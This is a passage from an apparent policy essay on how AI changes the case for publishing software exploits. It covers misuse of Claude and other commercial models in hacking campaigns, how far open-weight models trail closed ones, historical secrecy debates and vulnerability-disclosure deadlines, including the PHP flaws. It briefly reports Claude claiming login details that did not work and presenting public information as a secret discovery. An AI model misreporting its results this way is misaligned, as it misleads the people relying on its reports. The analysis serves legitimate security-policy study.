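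The group had built its own framework, mainly around open-source testing tools. The case therefore gives some support to the claim that public tools help attackers, but the group would probably have managed without a published agent. The operators were apparently capable, so the case also shows AI saving skilled people's time more than replacing their skill. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An experienced operator can catch such mistakes, but a beginner might waste days on them.

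Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the organisations concerned, but it did not publish technical indicators that would have let outsiders check its claims. It had an unusually good view of what the model did and a commercial interest in how people understood the incident. The FortiGate case is easier to check, since Amazon published the server addresses and another company then found something Amazon had not reported.

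### How far open-weight models trail

Anthropic could stop that campaign because the attackers were using its servers. Nobody can cut off someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. So it matters how soon models that anyone can download gain hacking abilities that first appeared in supervised models. Supervision is still far from perfect. The FortiGate attacker used commercial AI services in a campaign that lasted more than five weeks.

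In December 2025, Britain's AISI estimated that open models were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones overall. The gap in hacking may be longer. A few months earlier, AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trailed American ones most in software engineering and hacking tasks. Both estimates are now about a year old, and the field changes quickly.

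Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models still trail that trend by about four to eight months, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 15 months after its announcement, between March and July 2027. This forecast could easily be off by several months, because one model's lead is hard to measure and open models improve in jumps.

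Results from Heldt and colleagues' nonpublic tasks suggest that the gap may already be smaller. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attacks. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 and Kimi K3 averaged 0.52, and both come from Chinese developers known for open-weight releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13. These scores are only a rough guide to how much better one model is at hacking than another, because each average rests on nine or ten combinations of task and instructions in five software environments, the models ran in different surrounding software, and safeguards may have held some of them back. Even so, the scores make it hard to argue that open-weight models are years behind.

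The gap between open-weight and closed models hardly matters any more for attacks on the easiest targets. The FortiGate attacker used models that were available in January and February 2026. If open-weight models lag eight months behind closed ones, they would have reached that level by about October. An attacker who wants to try weak passwords on thousands of firewalls therefore probably no longer needs a commercial AI service. The closed models' remaining lead matters mainly for attacks on well-defended networks, where the FortiGate attacker gave up.

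## What restricting publication achieved in other fields

Restricting publication has worked best when only a few laboratories had the knowledge and using it also required scarce materials. Neither is usually true of attacks on software. Physicists, cryptographers, biologists and gun designers have had similar disputes over publication, and in most cases enough time has passed to see what the restrictions did.

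### Fission, 1939 and 1940

In 1935, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought his nuclear chain reaction would never work, and they were right about the versions he was considering at the time.

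The discovery of fission in December 1938 made the question practical. If a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had given up the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

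Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing. Fermi had answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!", but he agreed to accept a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, to hold their papers. By early April, two prominent British physicists, a rival team in Washington and the journal's editor had joined the plan. Niels Bohr also went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

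Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he didn't believe that everyone would honour a pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. If others broke it, his team would lose the credit and perhaps funding to develop nuclear power. An American press release had also wrongly stated that a Washington laboratory had already announced the French result. Columbia then also released its papers.

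On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Columbia's estimate of about two had made it look barely possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in both countries.

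Few publications are so clearly linked to a military programme. The episode also fits the unilateralist's curse, because one team's refusal undid the agreement among everyone else. But Joliot's doubts about the pact were reasonable, given what he knew.

After war broke out, Szilard tried again, starting with his own paper. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked it not to print them until he gave permission. He then asked Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that ordinary carbon would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him not to publish it. Szilard also got Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realising it, pointed to the easiest route to a bomb.

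In June two physicists at Berkeley published a closely related discovery without seeing its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was writing to journal editors, proposing that they send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and held the rest, and within weeks it controlled what American journals published on the subject. The government took no part. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and still nominally in force in June 1945. The *Physical Review* did not print the discovery of plutonium until 1946.

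Weart thinks this silence may have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940, German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. Researchers in Britain made a similar mistake, but unlike the Germans, they could eventually check their figure against Fermi's. However, some historians, including Mark Walker, have argued that German army officials learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement and decided that pure carbon would cost too much. If so, Fermi's number would have helped the Germans less than Weart supposed.

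The lack of publications also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for new articles on fission and found that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published any for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found this so suspicious that he wrote to Stalin. A small Soviet weapons programme began within months, though the Wilson Center credits intelligence reports as well as prodding from scientists. The censorship itself was public. In the early 1940s, TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced it, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

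Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked a year earlier. German troops were overrunning France as he wrote to the editors, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Nearly every important American physics paper also passed through one editor's office. The secret only had to last a few years, and during that time any rival would need factories as well as knowledge. A postwar committee on releasing atomic information, quoted by Manley (1950), doubted that concealing science could add to national security in the long term.

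### The hydrogen bomb article, 1979

Breit's committee relied on authors who wanted to cooperate. In March 1979 the US government went to court to stop the freelance writer Howard Morland, who did not want to cooperate, from publishing an article in the *Progressive* magazine that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article would speed up nuclear proliferation by helping foreign powers that wanted such a bomb, according to a press report from the time (*Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, Papers Past). Morland replied that all his information came from unclassified sources.

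Judge Robert Warren sided with the government, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its constitutional rights, but wrote that a mistaken ruling for it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

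The ban failed within months. The government admitted that it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as revealing as the article and put them on public library shelves, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. Physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a hobbyist, described the secret in another letter, which one newspaper published and several more threatened to publish. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

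The court order delayed the article by about eight months and made it famous. There is no public evidence that any country has built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. Warren's fear may still have been reasonable, since a country needs an ordinary nuclear bomb and a large industry before it can use such an article. The case shows how hard it is for a court to protect a secret that several outsiders can piece together, because each attempt to suppress one version prompts somebody to publish another.

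### Cryptography, 1977 to 2003

During the *Progressive* case, the NSA was also trying to slow academic research on encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had published the ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA accepted that they had used no classified material but regarded the technique as classified anyway.

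In July 1977 J. A. Meyer warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers that it might be breaking arms export laws. He gave only a home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, and told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October while they stood beside him on stage, and the government did nothing.

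The Patent Office was more forceful, ordering George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). It did not explain why or say how long the order would last. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an uproar, and the government lifted them within months.

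Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, first sought a law restricting cryptographic research. The internal history calls the bill "dead on arrival". He then organised a voluntary scheme in which authors sent their manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. If the agency objected, an author could appeal to a five-member committee or ignore the objection. Davida, who sat on the group that designed the scheme, cast the only vote against it because he feared it would become compulsory.

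By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and settled both cases with the authors. So the review scheme withheld very little. Its main purpose was to catch a rare "blockbuster" paper, but nobody could be sure that whoever wrote one would submit it. The scheme lasted about a decade and then, Inman recalled, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

Inman, who had run the NSA, also came to think that publication had done less damage than he had feared. People were slow to adopt the new methods, so foreign governments encrypted less than the NSA had expected. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would want to know how quickly researchers could get good encryption to the companies that needed it. But the NSA had also protected itself in less public ways. It persuaded IBM to shorten the key of the national encryption standard, which made the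 cipher easier to break, and it arranged to have a say in the Navy's research grants. These measures may have prevented some of the damage.

British secrecy did not keep others from discovering public-key cryptography. James Ellis, who worked for a British intelligence agency, had the idea in 1970, and two colleagues worked out practical versions by about 1973, according to a history on a Columbia University website. Diffie and Hellman discovered it independently about three years later. BBC's *Geeks v government* suggests that silencing the academics might have prevented the internet as we know it. That seems too strong, because if an idea is easy enough to rediscover despite secrecy, silencing one group won't suppress it for long.

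The US government could still use export law to control the programs themselves. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, asked the State Department whether he could post the source code of his encryption program on the internet. It said the program counted as a defence item and needed a licence. He sued in February 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, or restriction before publication (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). The rules exempted printed books, so supporters of PGP, another encryption program, published its code as a book and scanned it back into a computer in Europe.

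A federal appeals court agreed with Patel in May 1999. A week later, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) called it a "huge 'if'" whether the decision would remain the law. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could hear the case, but it never held the hearing. In January 2000 the government loosened the rules. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that the suit ended in October 2003, after a government lawyer promised that the government would not enforce several parts of the regulations.

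Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but people overstate his case when they cite it as settling that code is free speech. In 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code, but left the government some room to regulate it. By then the rules had mostly stopped working, because strong encryption programs were available worldwide.

### Dangerous pathogens

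Biologists have usually decided whether to publish only after a paper was finished and submitted to a journal. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, a mouse disease related to smallpox, much deadlier. It killed even some vaccinated animals. The researchers had consulted defence officials first, and the *Journal of Virology* printed the paper in full. Critics complained that it might inspire someone to try the same with smallpox. An American team later built on the work, making a deadlier strain and gaining some knowledge of how to treat it. There has been no known attack based on the work in the 25 years since it was published.

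The most serious attempt to withhold part of a biology paper involved research on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. In December a US advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The next month, flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

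The plan was to give the full papers only to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. Nobody found a workable way to do this or agreed on who would choose the recipients. Defenders of full disclosure had raised the same problem about exploit code a decade earlier. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting for publication unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were out by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and made him apply for a licence to submit it.

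The board's request delayed the details by about six months, but not the main result, which Fouchier had already described at a conference the previous September. The delay might have been useful if somebody had used it to prepare a vaccine or improve surveillance, as a software maker uses an embargo to write a patch, but it wasn't tied to any particular task.

The horsepox paper was even harder to contain. A team at the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with the stated aim of developing a better smallpox vaccine. Critics thought the work also showed how someone might recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated decades earlier. The press reported the synthesis in July 2017. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on dual-use research had approved it. Journals face the unilateralist's curse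 too, since an author can keep submitting a paper until one of them accepts it. A rejection by *PLOS ONE* would not have kept secret that horsepox could be synthesised, because people who followed the subject had known for six months.

### US policy after May 2025

The US government has moved its controls from publication to funding. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a biological agent more harmful) and called for a new policy within months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The government issued the policy on 20 July 2026.

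The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for such research. When a dangerous result is only possible, an independent body must review the project before an agency can fund it. Scientists whose work unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years.

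The policy is much softer on publication. It says that journals "should consider" setting up reviews for risky papers, and that editors could examine them more strictly than usual. Funded institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and grants can come with conditions on sharing results. But the official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

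This approach avoids the problem that the biosecurity board faced in 2011, because research that is never done produces no results to suppress. But it leaves gaps. Purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, remains allowed unless it involves countries or institutions that the government distrusts. Most privately funded work is also outside the rules, and according to the policy, covering all of it would take a new law. Foreign laboratories can do the research with their own money.

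It is also too early to say how the policy works in practice. It gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write detailed guidance, while NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 120 days, until mid-November 2026. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, said projects it had flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules worried that the vague wording would make it less clear what the government will fund.

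### Printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take them down, under the same arms export rules that Bernstein had challenged. The group complied, but by then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies were spreading on file-sharing sites that the State Department did not control.

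The order came far too late to contain the files. If just one downloader in a thousand had been willing to repost them, there would have been 100 new sources. The government could still pursue the much more modest aims of making the files harder to find and discouraging other designers from posting theirs under their own names.

Wilson's group sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let the group post them while the case went on. The judges reasoned that if the group won a temporary order and later lost the case, the files would stay online for good, whereas the harm to the group from waiting was temporary. They gave weight to this permanence even though the files had already been circulating for three years.

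In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication. The files went back up for a few days at the end of July before a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. Wilson then offered to sell the files to American customers by post. After further litigation, the Commerce Department took over regulating such files, and its rules require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. The original files remained available elsewhere throughout.

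Other designers have since published files for far more capable weapons, and rebels in Myanmar have used one of them. The stock of designs grew and improved despite the legal campaign, much as the proliferation argument would predict. How much harm this has done is less clear. Download counts don't show how many guns people printed, and an American criminal can usually get a better weapon without printing one. The files probably matter more in countries where guns are scarce. Japan dealt with printed guns by punishing the maker, and in 2014 a court there sentenced a man to two years in prison for producing them.

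### How well the analogies fit software

The table compares the four fields with attacks on software. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Cost of copying | Need for materials | Need for skill | Availability of a remedy | Likelihood of independent discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Tiny for a paper, huge for a bomb | Very high | Very high | Poor | High for the basic physics, lower for a working design |
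| Cryptography | Tiny | A computer | High to invent, low to use | For an eavesdropper, mostly users' mistakes | High |
| Dangerous pathogens | Tiny for a paper, higher for a virus | A laboratory and supplies | High, perhaps falling | Slow, sometimes none | Fairly high among specialists |
| Printable guns | Tiny for a file | A printer and parts | Low to moderate | None for the file, though police can seize guns | High |
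| Software attacks | Tiny | A computer | Low for a finished tool, higher for a description | A patch for many flaws, little for some techniques | Varies by flaw, probably rising with AI |

Information is easy to copy in every field, so the first column matters mainly in combination with the next two. Someone with a copied paper on fission was still years away from a weapon, partly because of the tacit knowledge involved, whereas a copied exploit may be ready to run.

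The best objection to using nuclear secrecy as a model for software is that withholding an exploit holds up much less. Breit's committee gained time because Germany also needed uranium, a suitable reactor material and many engineers, and a small delay in physics could hold up everything that depended on it. The better lesson from physics is how hard it is to coordinate. In April 1939 Szilard had nearly everyone's agreement to withhold results, and only two groups in the world were doing the crucial experiment, but he failed because Joliot's laboratory published anyway. Thousands of security researchers could do the same, and many of them would find Joliot's reasons convincing.

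Biology is a closer match in that its researchers also publish methods an outsider could misuse, but defending against them is harder. A software maker can often remove a flaw completely, while no one can do the same for a weakness in the human immune system. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine for HIV, and that when a virus is this hard to prepare for, publication loses one of its main benefits to defenders. The possible harm is also much greater, so it makes sense to be more cautious about a flu paper than about a bug in a web server. The contrast is weaker for devices that no longer receive updates, because publishing an exploit for one of them is unlikely to lead to a fix.

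Cryptography involved the same kind of people as software security, and often the same laws, but encryption protects whoever uses it. Hellman could argue in 1977 that weak commercial cryptography was a threat to national security, and Inman eventually agreed. An exploit protects nobody until someone uses it to build or test a defence, so the good outcome of publishing public-key cryptography is poor evidence for publishing exploits.

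The voluntary review scheme would be difficult to copy as well. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that it suited a field with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and a single agency that understood all of them. By August 2026, nearly 350 software flaws were becoming public every day. Review is more realistic for research on AI agents that carry out attacks. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers, about as many as the NSA had read by 1982, but the field is growing quickly and its authors work in many countries.

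Printable guns are the closest match to exploits in how they are copied, since both a gun file and an exploit let people use a design that they could not have made. Both are also nearly impossible to recall. The best objection to the comparison is that a gun file from 2013 works as well today as it did then, whereas an exploit from 2013 works only on machines that nobody has fixed. But exploits also reach much further, since one person with an exploit can attack thousands of organisations in other countries, while a printed gun threatens the people near whoever is holding it.

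The gun comparison therefore fits attack techniques and agent frameworks better than individual exploits. No patch removes a technique or a framework, and other people can keep improving it after the original author stops.

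## Rules for disclosing vulnerabilities

Unlike a printable gun design, a software flaw can usually be fixed, and disclosure rules are meant to allow time for the fix. The best-supported rule is a deadline of weeks or months, after which the researcher publishes the flaw whether or not the maker has fixed it. AI has made it harder to decide how long the deadline should be. Other people may now find the same flaw sooner, which favours a shorter deadline, but maintainers also have many more flaws to fix and so need more time.

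### How long to wait

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this choice. A planner, such as CERT/CC, learns of a flaw and gives the software's maker a protected period before publishing. The maker decides when to release a patch. A fast patch costs more to produce, while a slow one leaves users exposed for longer. The maker pays for the whole patch but bears only a share of the users' losses, which can be written as λ:

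cost to society = cost of patch + users' losses

cost to maker = cost of patch + λ × users' losses

Left alone, the maker therefore takes longer than would be best for everyone. The planner can hurry it by threatening to publish.

The numbers in this example are invented. A patch that takes t days costs the maker $3,600,000/t. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers find it themselves, and $9,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The maker bears a quarter of these losses, and everyone installs the patch as soon as it is released.

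The maker delays the patch until waiting another day would save it less than that day would add to its share of the losses. That point comes on day 120 if the flaw stays secret and on day 40 if it is already public. If a deadline falls between those days, the maker releases the patch on the deadline.

| Protected period | Patch released | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
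| None | Day 40 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |
| 30 days | Day 40 | $90,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | $80,000 | $45,000 | $125,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| No deadline | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Publishing at once produces the fastest patch but the worst result. Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure, which is consistent with this. The best period is 60 days, but 45 or 90 would be nearly as good, so in this example having a reasonable deadline matters more than getting it exactly right. With any of these three deadlines, the planner never has to publish an unpatched flaw.

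AI could shorten or lengthen the best disclosure period. If attackers became four times as good at finding secret flaws, so that users lost $4,000 a day before publication, the best period would fall to 40 days. A shorter period would not help, because this maker won't release a patch before day 40 even if the flaw is already public. If a flood of reports instead made each patch four times as expensive, the best period would rise to 120 days. With both changes it would be 80 days, longer than the original 60, so faster attackers do not necessarily justify shorter deadlines.

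Arora, Telang and Xu also noted that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround once they know about the flaw, the planner has more leverage and should shorten the period. This can leave users who cannot apply the workaround worse off.

For open-source software, the model's weakest assumption is that the maker can spend more to finish a patch sooner, since a volunteer with a full-time job may not be able to. There is reasonable evidence that publishing a flaw pressures commercial makers to patch it. In a study of patch release times, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that a maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public.

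### The deadlines in use

CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it is reported, whether or not a patch exists, although it can move the date if attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the fix is unusually hard. It chose 45 days to balance the public's need to know against software makers' need for time to respond.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software from many companies, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. A maker that promises to release a fix shortly after the deadline can get up to 14 extra days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

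Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade before adopting deadlines. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. In February 2015, the team added a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline. By July 2025, it had reported 1,927 flaws under this policy. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch.

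Judging by these numbers, makers work to the deadline, as they do in the model. Of the 298 flaws still unfixed on day 90, makers fixed 80% in the following two weeks. That is partly because the team grants extensions only to makers that expect to finish in that time, but nearly all of them apparently did. The record doesn't show how long makers would have taken to fix the same flaws without a deadline. Google is also hard for a software maker to ignore, so an unknown researcher with the same deadline might do worse.

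Users of the 60 unpatched products were most obviously worse off, but other researchers may be worse off too. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, and hopes to solve this by persuading more researchers to set one. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, offers projects and researchers a model policy with a 90-day maximum. But if every report has the same deadline, makers can no longer use the deadline to decide which to fix first.

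Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. Its reports usually describe one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably attack in some other way. This was a good argument when building the rest required a skilled person, but it is weaker if an AI agent can do much of that work. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Dream whose team saw an attacker produce a working exploit for a critical flaw nine hours after its disclosure. One fast attacker doesn't show what is typical, but nine hours is far less than the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a fix.

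### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the maker and the product and gives the report's date and deadline, but does not describe the flaw. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explains that many of the flaws it finds are in components such as chips and their drivers. The component's maker may write a fix promptly, but a phone manufacturer still has to build it into its own update. With an early announcement, the manufacturer knows to expect a fix and can ask about it.

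Willis answers "No" to the question of whether this will help attackers, and calls the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint". Others have since become less confident that hints are harmless, partly because an AI agent found related flaws in cohttp so quickly once it knew where to look. OpenAI also warned in its October 2026 proposal for handling critical flaws that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

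Project Zero's announcements give away less than the cohttp report did, because they name the product but not the kind of mistake. People already assume that Windows has undiscovered flaws, and someone who learns that Google has found one still has tens of millions of lines of code to search. For a small library, the name might narrow the search to a few thousand lines, which an agent could read in minutes. The trial therefore seems reasonable for big products with many manufacturers downstream, but hard to justify for small ones with none. Willis accepts that a maker with nobody downstream may get unwelcome attention without any benefit, but prefers one simple rule for everyone.

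Even if the trial helps no attackers, it could still fail, because fixes will reach users no sooner if manufacturers ignore the announcements or the component's maker won't tell them anything more. Its success should be measurable, because the dates of each report and each phone's update are public.

### Proving possession without revealing details

A company that has found thousands of flaws may want to prove it without describing them. Anthropic does this with cryptographic commitments. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or construct a different text that produces it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company hashes each finding's details with SHA-3-512, a standard function, and records the resulting string in a public ledger.

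When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the ledger. A match proves that it had exactly that text when it published the hash. It doesn't prove that the flaw was serious, or that Anthropic had told the maker. The hash can leak information if the text is short and predictable, because an outsider can hash guesses until one matches. The usual protection is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it.

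The ledger is most useful for holding Anthropic to its own deadlines. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard's launch, VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past a 90-day deadline, and that another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing this without a public record. VulnCheck also complained that the disclosure policy contradicted itself.

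Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. It provides for earlier publication if a patch comes out and makes an exception for compelling security reasons. These deadlines are much stricter than Project Zero's 90-day rule. They may suit a company that expects other AI models to find the same flaws soon, but they shift the risk to users of software whose maintainers cannot work that fast.

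OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), by contrast, commits to no strict timeline. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent, but may publish without it if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the maker has not acted diligently. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects AI to find more complicated bugs, which may take longer to fix. This flexibility is easier on small projects, but it also brings back the problem that led Project Zero to adopt deadlines, since a maker that doesn't know when OpenAI will publish without its consent has less reason to hurry.

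### The PHP flaws

The biggest test of these rules so far came in October 2026 and involved PHP, an open-source programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, describes two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

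One of those developers had noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024. The security team devised several possible fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The work kept stalling because the team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, and because nobody knew of a way to exploit the problem. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. The problem immediately became the top priority, and PHP released the fix on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

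A private demonstration led to a fix in ten weeks, after two years of discussion had not. This is good evidence for sending maintainers a working exploit, but little evidence for the value of publishing one. The case also supports longer deadlines. Project Zero's 90 days would have been enough, but CERT/CC's usual 45 days would have run out on 25 September, 26 days before the fix was ready, and Anthropic's 30 days on 10 September. CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow exceptions and might well have made one.

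Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports an interview with a security engineer who worked on the fixes. Much of the time before the announcement went into distributing the patch. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a version built by Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or another distributor. These distributors needed the patch early so that their users could update on the day of the announcement. Cloudflare and other firms prepared rules to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated.

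The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, about two days before the planned release, when their catalogue numbers began circulating online. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. PHP brought the release forward by a day. Chainguard, one of the distributors, published software containing the fix more than six hours before the release, and the foundation accused it of breaking the embargo. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's requests for comment.

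If attackers need about nine hours to turn a disclosure into an exploit, Chainguard gave them most of that time before other users could update. But the foundation found no working exploit among those circulating on the evening of 20 October. Volker Dusch, the engineer Barnes interviewed, said that several supposed exploits worked only against a specially weakened copy of PHP. As far as the foundation could tell, nobody posted a working attack that evening based on the rumour, two catalogue numbers and video, though someone might have built one and kept quiet.

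Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process a model in some ways but says that it broke down at the critical moment. That judgment is a little harsh, since the embargo protected users for about 70 of the 71 days. Even so, many website owners took their sites offline as a precaution, and Cloudflare saw attempted attacks on the day of the release.

The October release did not fix everything. Two days later PHP disclosed a related flaw and recommended a workaround until the next regular release. Dusch called the flaw minor in comparison. In mid-November PHP announced updates for it and described them as critical (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The November release also corrected an incomplete fix from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Publishing the workaround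 four weeks before the patch protected people who read the advisory but showed attackers a flaw they could use against those who didn't, as Arora, Telang and Xu's model would predict.

### Who hears first

OpenAI used its experience with PHP to propose a process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. The maintainers and a few researchers confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around it.
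2. Selected distributors, hosting companies and security firms get early access so that they can prepare.
3. The group brings in governments. In the PHP case these included CISA and the White House's cyber director.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

An organisation should get early access to information about a flaw only if it can protect others, needs time to act and can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision, and each recipient gets only the information its job requires, which may range from signs of an attack to a working exploit. If the flaw leaks or attackers start using it, the group reconsiders the timetable.

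Telling people in stages limits the risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation that knows the secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any week. If 100 organisations know for nine weeks, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999^900, or about 59%. If ten know for nine weeks and the other 90 hear only in the last week, the chance falls to about 16%, and most of that risk comes near the end, when a leak does less damage. The PHP secret leaked at about that point.

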